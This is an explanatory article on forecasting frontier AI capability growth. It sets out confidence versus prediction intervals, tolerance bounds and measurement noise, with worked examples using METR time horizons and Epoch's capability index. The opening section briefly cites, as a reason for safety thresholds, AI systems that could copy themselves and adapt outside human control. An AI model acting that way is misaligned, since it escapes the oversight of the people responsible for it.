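# Prediction intervals and fitted trend lines in forecasting AI capability growth

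## Capability trends and the question a safety allowance asks

A capability trend is a line or curve that researchers fit to the measured abilities of successive AI models, plotted against release date or training computation. AI developers and outside testers extend these lines past the newest model to judge how capable the next one may be. They often draw a shaded band around the line, which may be a confidence interval, a range for the average capability at a given date, or a prediction interval, a wider range for one particular future model. The difference matters when a developer uses the chart to set a growth allowance, which is the multiple or number of points by which it assumes the next model can exceed the last one it assessed. By staying at least this far below a danger threshold, the developer hopes that no model will pass the threshold unnoticed between two assessments.

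### Why evaluators extrapolate

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) observed that many developers of the most advanced models had committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The dangers at issue include AI systems that develop chemical or biological weapons on their own, or that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Under such a policy, a model below a capability threshold can run with lighter safeguards. If a later model passes the threshold before anyone measures its capabilities, it runs for a while with safeguards meant for a weaker model.

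Continuous measurement would solve this, but a thorough test is slow. Kwa and most of the co-authors worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff first get the model working with suitable software tools. They then launch six attempts at each task, about a thousand runs in all, and human reviewers check the runs in which the model may have cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a measurement included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

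A frontier model here means one that scored highest on the measure in question when it came out. The research organisation Epoch AI lists five successive frontier models released between 11 December 2025 and 9 June 2026, four to eight weeks apart. An evaluator that tested every six months would have tested only the last of the five.

A developer also has to plan before a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that developers usually know in advance how much computation a training run will use, but can test capabilities only during or after development. Until then they have to forecast from earlier models, and the paper judged such forecasts probably still "highly unreliable", given how much forecasters disagreed with one another.

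Some risk assessments explicitly extend their conclusions to future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic argued that its assessment of two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, also applied to future models within a stated scope. Such an argument requires some view of how much more capable those future models could be.

### What the trends measure

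The oldest measure is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that a model gets right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) notes that errors in the questions may hold even a perfect model below 100%, and that guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question. Near either limit, models of quite different ability get almost the same score. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, with scores bunched near the upper limit, within one to three years. The trend in a single score must therefore flatten eventually, even if the underlying capability keeps growing.

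METR devised the time horizon partly to escape this problem. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The time horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model spends working. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measure has no ceiling in principle, but in practice it is limited by the supply of long tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that evaluators bracket a model between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot.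 Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, too few harder ones remain to set an upper bound on its ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single scale. Some models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, and a statistical procedure uses these overlaps to infer how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model gains more from doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. The method assumes that one number can represent a model's general ability, an assumption that Ho and colleagues concede is untrue but adopt for simplicity. Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, new data can slightly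 change a model's ECI even if nobody has tested that model again, which matters for anyone who stores old forecasts.

Unlike these measures, effective compute usually serves as an input to a forecast, plotted on the horizontal axis in place of a release date. It is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) adjusted for better algorithms so that models from different years can be compared, and it has no ceiling. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compares the compute used to train a 2018 model with the compute needed to enlarge 2012 models until they matched it. Researchers now typically estimate the adjustment by fitting scaling laws (formulas that link a model's performance to its size and training data) to models from different years, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does.

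The adjustment is less well defined than a count of operations, however, because it depends on which performance measure the old and new methods must match, and on scale. The economic model *GATE* (2025) describes a hypothetical innovation that halves the cost of training a tiny model but cuts the cost for an enormous one tenfold, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as varying with the amount of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises regulators against relying on effective compute for now but finds it suitable inside companies, which can use it to decide when during training to run safety tests.

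### Why the axis is logarithmic

Lee gives rounded time horizons for four OpenAI models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. On a linear axis a metre tall, with GPT-5 at the top, GPT-3.5 would sit less than three millimetres from the bottom and GPT-4 about two centimetres, so three years of progress would look almost flat at first and then rise steeply.

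A logarithmic axis spaces values by ratio, so the step from 1 hour to 2 hours takes up as much room as the step from 8 hours to 16. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage climbs the same distance on this axis in every period, which makes a straight line. A log-linear fit is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of a measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) treats time horizons this way because the logarithm puts progress on a roughly linear scale.

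The ECI doesn't need this step because its scale is already linear, meaning that a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points matched a doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth in ECI points corresponds roughly to steady percentage growth in the time horizon.

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, so a band that looks symmetrical around a trend line covers more hours above the line than below it. If the line is at 4 hours and models commonly land within a factor of two of it, the band runs from 2 hours to 8, which is 4 hours above the line and 2 below. A growth allowance for time horizons or effective compute is therefore a multiple, while one for the ECI is a number of points.

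### The average and the next case

A fitted line estimates the average capability of models released on each date, assuming a straight line describes the trend correctly. Individual models fall above or below the line, and the difference between a model's measured capability and the line's value for its release date is its residual.

An average and a single case need different ranges, as rolling a die shows. The average of many rolls settles near 3.5, and recording more rolls makes the estimate of that average more precise. But the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6, no matter how many rolls came before it.

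A confidence interval on the trend corresponds to the range for the average roll of a die. If the trend model is right, the interval narrows towards zero as data accumulate. A prediction interval corresponds to the range for the next roll. It combines uncertainty about the trend line with the scatter of individual AI models around it, so more data can narrow it only up to a point. Forecasting AI is harder than forecasting a die roll because the faces of a die are known beforehand, whereas forecasters have to estimate the scatter from the few AI models released so far.

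People confuse the two intervals often enough that the University of Texas's *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed* treats it as a statistical mistake in its own right. It explains that the same point on the fitted line is the best estimate for both the average and a single case, which is perhaps why people use the narrower confidence interval for both. That interval leaves out the scatter of individual cases, which is typically the larger part of the uncertainty about a single case. For repeated measurements of one quantity, the simplest setting, Luko and Neubauer (*ASTM Standardization News*, 2011) state that the prediction interval for one future observation is always wider than the confidence interval for the mean.

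A prediction interval is valid only if the future observation comes from the same process as the past ones, under the same conditions, and AI forecasters cannot take that for granted. An interval computed from past AI models assumes that the next one will scatter around the same line in the same way, and a new training method could suddenly break that assumption. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) lists five sources of forecast error: the randomness of the individual case, error in the estimated slope and level of the trend, a poor choice of the statistical model's settings, a statistical model that never suited the historical data, and one that suited the data but then stopped applying. A confidence interval covers only the error in slope and level. A prediction interval should ideally cover all five, but the textbook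 version takes the shape of the trend as given and covers only the first two, so even a correctly computed interval is better read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### Growth rate, next model, crossing date

People use the same chart to estimate how fast average capability is rising, how capable the next model will be, and when models will cross some threshold. Each estimate needs a different kind of range.

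The growth rate is the slope of the trend line, and a confidence interval is the proper range for it. Kwa and colleagues expressed the rate as a doubling time, about seven months for the time horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025. METR also measured pace in its autumn 2026 examination of Anthropic, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes. It compared recent progress on a benchmark index with progress in earlier years, counting some models that Anthropic had not yet released, and put an interval around the ratio. The ratio is useful for judging whether AI development is speeding up, but even a reader who knew it exactly would not know how capable the next model will be.

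To estimate a crossing date, a forecaster picks a threshold and finds the date at which the trend line reaches it. Kwa and colleagues did this for a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and obtained a range from late 2028 to early 2031. Because the line tracks the average, the crossing date is a poor guide to when the first model will reach the threshold. If models scatter evenly around the line, about half of those released on the crossing date are already over the threshold, and one with a large positive residual may have passed it months before.

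A growth allowance depends on how capable the next model will be. Suppose a developer has set a danger threshold at 160 ECI points, and the average score rises by three to five points between assessments, a range that reflects uncertainty about the slope of the trend line. The latest model lies on the line and scored 155, so the developer adopts an allowance of five points and keeps its existing safeguards. The average for the next model is then between 158 and 160, which is within the limit. But if single models often score three points above or below the line, a score of 161 to 163 would not be unusual. The allowance would then be too small, even though the developer was right about the average.

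Charts do not always make the right range easy to find. The shaded region in the main chart of Kwa and colleagues is a 95% confidence interval, obtained by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts at them. It shows how far the trend might shift with a different sample of tasks, and is not meant as a range for the next release. In its chart of the ECI as of September 2026, Epoch AI reports an interval for the growth rate and draws a separate ribbon that it labels a 90% prediction interval for the next model on the frontier.

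Only the upper edge of such a ribbon matters for a safety allowance. If the next model is weaker than expected, the developer has taken heavier precautions than it needed, which wastes money and time but endangers nobody. The developer therefore needs an upper prediction bound, a level that the next model should stay below with a stated probability. Epoch AI's ribbon runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forecast, so the next frontier model should fall below its upper edge 95 times in 100. Whether 95 is enough depends on how bad it would be to cross the threshold, which statistics cannot settle. Because frontier models arrive four to eight weeks apart, several may appear before the following assessment, and the allowance has to hold for the most capable of them. Luko and Neubauer note that an interval meant to contain several future observations must be wider than an interval for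 one.

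## What regression theory says about the next model

With one extra term in a formula, the calculation that fits a trend line also gives a range for one future model. AI forecasters have few models to work from, so this range is wide, and small shortcuts in computing it can make it far too narrow.

### The straight-line model

In its usual form, the straight-line model is

y = α + βx + ε

Here x is a model's release date and y is the logarithm of its measured capability. The true line has level α and slope β, which nobody observes directly, and ε is the model's deviation from that line. Base-2 logarithms are convenient for time horizons because one unit then equals one doubling. With horizons measured in minutes, a one-hour horizon is about 5.9 (2^5.9 ≈ 60) and a two-hour horizon is about 6.9.

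Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a course text on fitting straight lines, summarizes the assumptions behind the standard formulas as LINE: linearity, independent errors, normal errors and equal error variances. Average capability must follow a straight line over time, and a model's error is its deviation from that line. One model's error must carry no information about another's, which is doubtful when a developer builds each model on the last. The errors must also follow a bell curve with the same spread at every date, although the newest models are the hardest to measure.

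Prediction intervals are more sensitive than confidence intervals to the assumption that scatter is normal. With plenty of data, a confidence interval on the trend still works when the scatter is far from normal, because it describes an average, and averages tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the scatter. A prediction interval for the next model describes a single case, so this averaging doesn't apply. Penn State also restricts both formulas to values of x within the range of the data. A forecast of the next model always falls outside that range, so it assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last point, where no data can confirm it.

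### Deriving the two standard errors

Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. That line always passes through the point of averages, where x̄ is the mean release date and ȳ the mean log capability. Its value at a new date x₀ is therefore

ŷ₀ = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄)

where b is the estimated slope. The fitted line can be wrong in its height at the middle of the data, or in its tilt.

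The height is an average of n values. If each has scatter with standard deviation σ, the variance of the average (its standard deviation squared) is σ²/n. The slope is a weighted sum of the same values:

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx, with Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The quantity Sxx measures how widely the release dates spread. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives the slope a variance of σ²/Sxx. An error in the slope moves the line at x₀ by that error times the distance x₀ − x̄, so it contributes σ²(x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx to the variance there. Errors in height and tilt are uncorrelated, because the weights xᵢ − x̄ sum to zero, and so the two variances simply add. With an estimate s in place of the unknown σ, the standard error of the fitted mean is

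s·√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

A new model differs from the fitted line for two reasons: the fitted line misses the true one, and the model has scatter of its own. The new model played no part in the fit, so its scatter is independent of the line's error, and the variances add again. The standard error for a new observation is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) reaches the same result this way. The formulas differ only in the 1 under the root, which represents the next model's own scatter. The term 1/n is the uncertainty about the line's height, and it shrinks with every model added. The last term is the uncertainty about the slope. It is zero at the average release date and grows with the square of the distance from that date, so both intervals widen as forecasts extend further into the future.

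A confidence interval widens faster than a prediction interval as the predictor moves away from its average. A Penn State example fits skin cancer deaths to latitude for 49 US states, with an average latitude of 39.5 degrees north. At 40 degrees, the 95% confidence interval for mean mortality is 11 deaths per 10 million people wide, and the prediction interval for a single place is 78 wide. At 28 degrees, at the far southern end, the widths are 30 and 82. The confidence interval has nearly tripled, but the prediction interval has grown by only 6%, because most of its width already came from the scatter of individual places.

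Forecasters calculate the estimate s by squaring the residuals, adding them up, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. They subtract 2 because two numbers, the line's level and slope, were chosen to fit the line as closely as possible to the points. With only two models, the line would run exactly through both points and leave no information about scatter.

Turning a standard error into an interval requires a multiplier. If forecasters knew σ, the multiplier for 95% would be 1.96, from the normal distribution. But s is only an estimate of σ, and when it is too small, the next model can easily fall many multiples of s from the line. Student's t distribution allows for this with heavier tails. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, n − 2. The multiplier is 2.78 for six models, 2.23 for twelve, and 1.98 for a hundred.

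### Six models and a forecast

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. Six of those models are enough for an example worked by hand, but a serious forecast should use every suitable model.

| Model | Release date | x (years) | Time horizon (minutes) | y (log₂ minutes) | Fitted value | Residual |
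|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 14 March 2023 | 0.00 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 1.07 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 November 2023 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 2.80 | −0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1.95 | 60 | 5.91 | 6.28 | −0.37 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.09 | 121 | 6.92 | 6.65 | +0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2.40 | 214 | 7.74 | 7.47 | +0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.70 | 320 | 8.32 | 8.27 | +0.05 |

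The average release date is 1.63 years after the first model, the average of y is 5.42, and Sxx is 5.67. The slope is 2.67 doublings a year, or one doubling every 4.5 months (137 days). METR's own estimate for models released since 2023 is 131 days, so the subset is roughly representative. The slope has a standard error of 0.28 doublings a year, and its 95% confidence interval corresponds to doubling times between 3.5 and 6.3 months.

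The squared residuals add up to 1.73. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives s = 0.66 doublings, so one standard deviation of scatter is a factor of about 1.6. The two versions of GPT-4 account for 84% of the squared residuals. They came out eight months apart in 2023 with almost the same time horizon, so no steadily rising line can pass close to both. The four later models all lie within 0.4 doublings of the line.

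A model released on 5 February 2026 has x₀ = 2.90, which is 1.27 years past the average date. Its fitted value is 5.42 + 2.67 × 1.27 = 8.80, and 2 to the power 8.80 is 447 minutes, about seven and a half hours. Under the square root, 1/n is 0.17 and the slope term is 0.28, which sum to 0.45. The standard error of the fitted mean is therefore 0.66 × √0.45 = 0.44 doublings, and the standard error for a new model is 0.66 × √1.45 = 0.79 doublings.

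Multiplying each by 2.78 gives half-widths of 1.23 doublings for the confidence interval and 2.20 for the prediction interval, or factors of 2.3 and 4.6 in either direction. The average model of that date should have a time horizon between 3.2 and 17.4 hours, but the next model's could be anywhere from 1.6 to 34 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on that day. METR (2026) puts its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, 1.6 times the fitted value. This figure includes METR's March 2026 correction to how it fits success curves, but the six values in the table predate the correction. The figure METR first reported is therefore the fairer comparison. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, gives it as about 14.5 hours, which is 1.9 times the fitted value.

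Either figure lies inside both intervals, but that is a poor reason to prefer the narrower one, because a 95% confidence interval from these six dates would contain the next model about 80% of the time if the assumptions hold. Metavert also lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, at about 6.4 hours. The two models are therefore nearly a factor of two apart, with one well above the line and the other a little below it.

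Both intervals widen as the forecast gets longer, but not dramatically. At the centre of the data, the confidence interval extends a factor of 1.7 in either direction and the prediction interval a factor of 3.9. For a model released a year after Claude Opus 4.5, the factors are 3.4 and 5.8. None of these figures accounts for a change in the trend, which is probably the main danger of a long forecast.

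### What more data would change

If METR had measured more models, with the same scatter and the same spread of release dates, the multiplier and the uncertainty about the line would both be smaller. The table gives the two 95% intervals for 5 February 2026, as factors above and below the line, and the chance that the confidence interval would contain the next model.

| Models in the fit | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Chance that the confidence interval contains the next model |
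|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 80% |
| 12 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 64% |
| 24 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 48% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 25% |
| No limit | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0% |

As more models are added, the confidence interval narrows towards the fitted line, but the prediction interval narrows only to a factor of about 2.4 on either side (1.96 times 0.66 doublings). Using the confidence interval as a prediction interval therefore becomes a bigger mistake as the data improve. With six models, it lowers coverage, the share of cases in which an interval contains what later happens, by 15 percentage points. With a hundred models, three out of four new releases would fall outside the supposed 95% interval.

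Going from six models to twelve narrows the prediction interval from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 3.1. Most of that gain comes from a better estimate of the scatter, which lowers the multiplier from 2.78 to 2.23, rather than from a better estimate of the line. Six models give only a rough estimate of the scatter. With s = 0.66 and four degrees of freedom, a standard 95% interval for σ runs from 0.39 to 1.9 doublings. The floor of 2.4 is therefore also a rough estimate, and the true floor could be as low as 1.7 or as high as 13. More measurements of past models would help narrow that range.

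### The cost of 1.96

The common rule that a 95% interval is "plus or minus two standard errors" works for large samples, but with six models the multiplier should be 2.78. Using 1.96 instead shrinks the prediction interval from a factor of 4.6 to 2.9, and lowers its upper end from 34 hours to 22. The interval would be labeled 95% but have a real coverage of 88%, so the next model would land outside it about one time in eight instead of one in twenty.

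A cruder practice is to draw parallel lines 2s above and below the trend. This ignores both the uncertainty about the line and the correction for a poorly known σ. The resulting band extends a factor of about 2.4 either way, which would be appropriate with unlimited data. With six models, its coverage for 5 February 2026 is about 82%, only slightly better than the confidence interval's.

Both shortcuts make the interval too narrow, especially when data are scarce. AI forecasters are tempted to make data scarcer when training methods change, by discarding old models and fitting only the latest ones. The smaller sample may give a more accurate slope, but it leaves fewer degrees of freedom. A fit to four models has two, for which the 95% multiplier is 4.30.

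### Upper bounds

A developer concerned only about the next model being too capable can put all of its 5% risk on the upper side. For four degrees of freedom the one-sided multiplier is 2.13, so the 95% upper prediction bound is 2.13 × 0.79 = 1.69 doublings above the line. This is 3.2 times the trend value, or 24 hours. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval, 34 hours, is a 97.5% upper bound, because half of the 5% lies below the interval. Using the normal multiplier, 1.645, would again make the bound too low, at 18 hours, and the chance of exceeding it would be almost 9%.

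With so few data, asking for more certainty raises the bound sharply. A 90% bound is a factor of 2.3 above the line, whereas a 99% bound is a factor of 7.8 above it, or 58 hours. The higher the stated probability, the more the bound depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and six residuals are too few to tell whether the tail of the real scatter has that shape. Penn State warns of this sensitivity to normality, which is most severe when a high-probability bound rests on so few data.

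A forecaster can bound the next result without assuming a normal distribution. If n past observations and the next one all come from the same process, in no particular order, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the next one exceeds all the past ones with probability 1/(n + 1). Residuals from a fitted line meet this condition only roughly. With six past models, the next model's residual would exceed the largest so far about one time in seven, and a 95% bound would require 19 past models. A forecaster who quotes a 95% bound from six models is relying on the normal assumption for the additional confidence.

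### The highest of several models

The more models are released before the next assessment, the more likely it is that at least one will exceed a bound calculated for a single model. Suppose forecasters know the trend line and the scatter around it exactly, and five models are due whose deviations from the line are independent. If each has a 95% chance of staying below the bound, the chance that all five do is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

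The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted risk equally among the models. For three models and a total risk of 5%, each gets 1.67%. With the six-model fit, this raises the multiplier from 2.13 to 3.19 and the bound from 24 hours to 43. For five models, each gets 1%, so the bound is the 58 hours already found for a single model at 99%. Based on Epoch AI's list of frontier models, five is a realistic number for a six-month gap between assessments. The calculation treats all the models as released on 5 February. The trend line doubles every four and a half months, so the forecasts for later models would be higher.

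Bonferroni bounds are somewhat too cautious here because they hold however the models' errors are related. All the forecasts share one fitted line and one value of s. If the line is too low for one model, it is too low for the others, so failures tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one failure is smaller than the sum of the separate risks. An exact bound would be lower, though still well above the bound for one model.

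Other intervals for several future observations look similar but are unsuitable for a safety allowance. ASTM Standardization News mentions intervals meant to contain at least four of the next five observations, but the fifth could then fall outside, which is the failure a safety allowance should prevent. *Prediction Limits*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the formula for the mean of m new observations, which replaces the 1 under the root with 1/m. With m = 1, this is the ordinary prediction interval, and as m grows, it approaches the confidence interval. For the six-model line, with the slope term added, the 95% interval for the average of the next five models is a factor of 2.8 either way. It is narrower than the interval for one model because high and low scatter partly cancel, but a weak model does not offset the danger from a strong one.

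According to Carnegie Mellon, the usual confidence limits hold for one chosen date at a time, and limits meant to enclose the entire line must be constructed differently. In the six-model fit, the standard method raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 3.73, which widens the confidence interval for 5 February 2026 from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 3.1.

### When one fit has to last

According to Carnegie Mellon, the 95% in a prediction interval is the share of new cases that fall inside their intervals over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Each repetition involves collecting new data, fitting a new line and predicting one new case. The intervals from any single fitted line may cover more or less than 95% of new cases, and predicting more cases from the same line does not bring its coverage closer to 95%.

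If the assumptions hold, about a quarter of fits to six models would give a "95%" upper bound that fewer than 95% of new models stay below, because the line is too low or s is too small. Bounds from the other fits cover more than 95% of new models, which brings the average back to 95%, but a developer has only one fit and cannot tell which kind it is.

A tolerance bound deals with this by specifying both the share of future cases that should fall below it and the confidence that this particular fit achieves that share. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of models released on 5 February 2026 would fall below it, the bound has to be 7.9 times the value on the six-model line, or about 59 hours, compared with 24 hours for the prediction bound.

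The choice between the prediction bound and the tolerance bound depends on how a developer uses the forecast. The prediction bound is reasonable if the developer refits the line after every release and forecasts only the next one, because its errors then vary from one forecast to the next. A developer that sets one margin in a policy and applies it to every model for years repeats any error in the single fit behind it, so it has better reason to accept the wider tolerance bound. Neither bound is yet a growth allowance, which is measured from the last model assessed, not from the trend line.

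### From doublings back to hours

These calculations use a logarithmic scale, and converting the results back from logarithms affects averages and bounds differently. The fitted value of 8.80 is the estimated average of the logarithms. Raising 2 to that power gives the median time horizon rather than the average, as long as the scatter is symmetrical on the log scale. Half of the models released on that date should therefore have time horizons above 447 minutes.

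The average time horizon is higher than the median of 447 minutes. For example, models at 894 and 224 minutes are each one doubling from 447, but their average is 559. If the scatter in doublings is normal with a standard deviation of 0.66, the average exceeds the median by about 11%, at roughly 500 minutes. For the same reason, converting the confidence interval to minutes gives a range for the median time horizon, which Carnegie Mellon cautions is not a range for the mean.

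Prediction limits keep their probability when converted from the log scale to hours, so a 95% upper bound is still a 95% upper bound. This is because taking logarithms preserves order. A model's value is below 24 hours exactly when its logarithm is below the logarithm of 24 hours, so the two events have the same probability. A forecaster who adds 11% to the fitted value to get an average should not add it to the bound.

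## Measurement noise in single models and why the scatter is unequal

Every point on a time-horizon chart is an estimate with some error. The straight-line formulas combine that error with the real differences between models in a single number, s, which they assume is the same at every date. METR's data violate this assumption because the newest models have time horizons close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where the test is least precise.

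### How METR estimates one time horizon

METR's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. Each of a model's six to eight attempts at a task counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits the success curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For each model separately, METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

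The human time t is also uncertain. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of professionals who completed the task, or an expert's estimate when it has no usable times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks have such estimates. The share is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31.

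Repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts were independent and the success curve gave the right odds. A model can usually either do a task or not, so precision depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has.

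METR computes confidence intervals for single models with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the success curve to the resulting sample. Some families drop out of a given round and others appear more than once. The interval is the middle 95% of the fitted horizons after many rounds. It mostly measures how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

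### Wider and lopsided intervals near the top

METR's published intervals vary considerably in width. The last column of the table gives an approximate standard error for each, which is the interval's width in doublings divided by 3.92 (twice 1.96).

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above | Standard error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
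| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 | 0.95 |

The interval for o3 is nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. From GPT-5 onwards, the upper side is longer. In the interval Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6, the upper side is about twice as long as the lower side, measured in doublings.

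The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain because the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's figures imply that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 50% of the time at 12 hours, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. At that slope, doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the chance of success by only ten percentage points. An error of ten points in the measured success rate on long tasks, or about three of the 31 longest, therefore changes the estimated time horizon by a factor of two. The curve still gives the model a 37% chance at 30 hours, where the suite ends, so almost nothing in the results rules out a much higher horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 hours or to 20.

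GPT-4's interval is as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, and o3, in the middle of the range, has the narrowest, so the scatter doesn't simply grow over time. A likely reason is that human completion time is a poor predictor of difficulty for tasks of a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so a small change in the sample of tasks can greatly change a horizon in that region.

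The width of the interval also depends on the test. With METR's older suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. It fell to 2.3 times after METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks far longer than the original ones. This should move the imprecise region further up the scale. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the post that accompanied the update, concludes that the capabilities were getting harder to measure.

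### Analysis choices that move the newest models

The bootstrap varies the sample of tasks but holds the shape of the success curve and the human times fixed. In March 2026, METR published a note on how the estimates change when these two vary. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time and was therefore the least constrained by the data.

The note followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Until 3 March, the procedure included regularization, a penalty on large values of β, which made every success curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon rises. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

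Failures on easy tasks distort the curve in the same way. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large influence on the fit and flatten its slope. METR tested this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR then tried about a dozen other curves, including ones with a reliability ceiling of 99.5%, thicker tails, or no fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Of the curves METR compared, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

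About 15% of the task suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changes most models' time horizons by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop comes from a handful of machine-learning optimization tasks, on which the model passed 86 to 100% of attempts and its predecessor passed half or fewer. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of work.

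METR was least sure about the effect of noisy task lengths. It calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. A model that solves them receives too much credit. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

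METR also tried SIMEX, a method that adds extra noise to the data, records how the result changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. After the correction, four success curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so some of the apparent disagreement between curves seems to come from noise in the task lengths.

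METR points out that reasonable choices mostly leave the estimates inside the published intervals. This is somewhat reassuring about single models but less so about the trend, because nearly all of the changes lower the newest horizons and barely change the older ones. They would therefore flatten the fitted line and lower its forecast for the next model.

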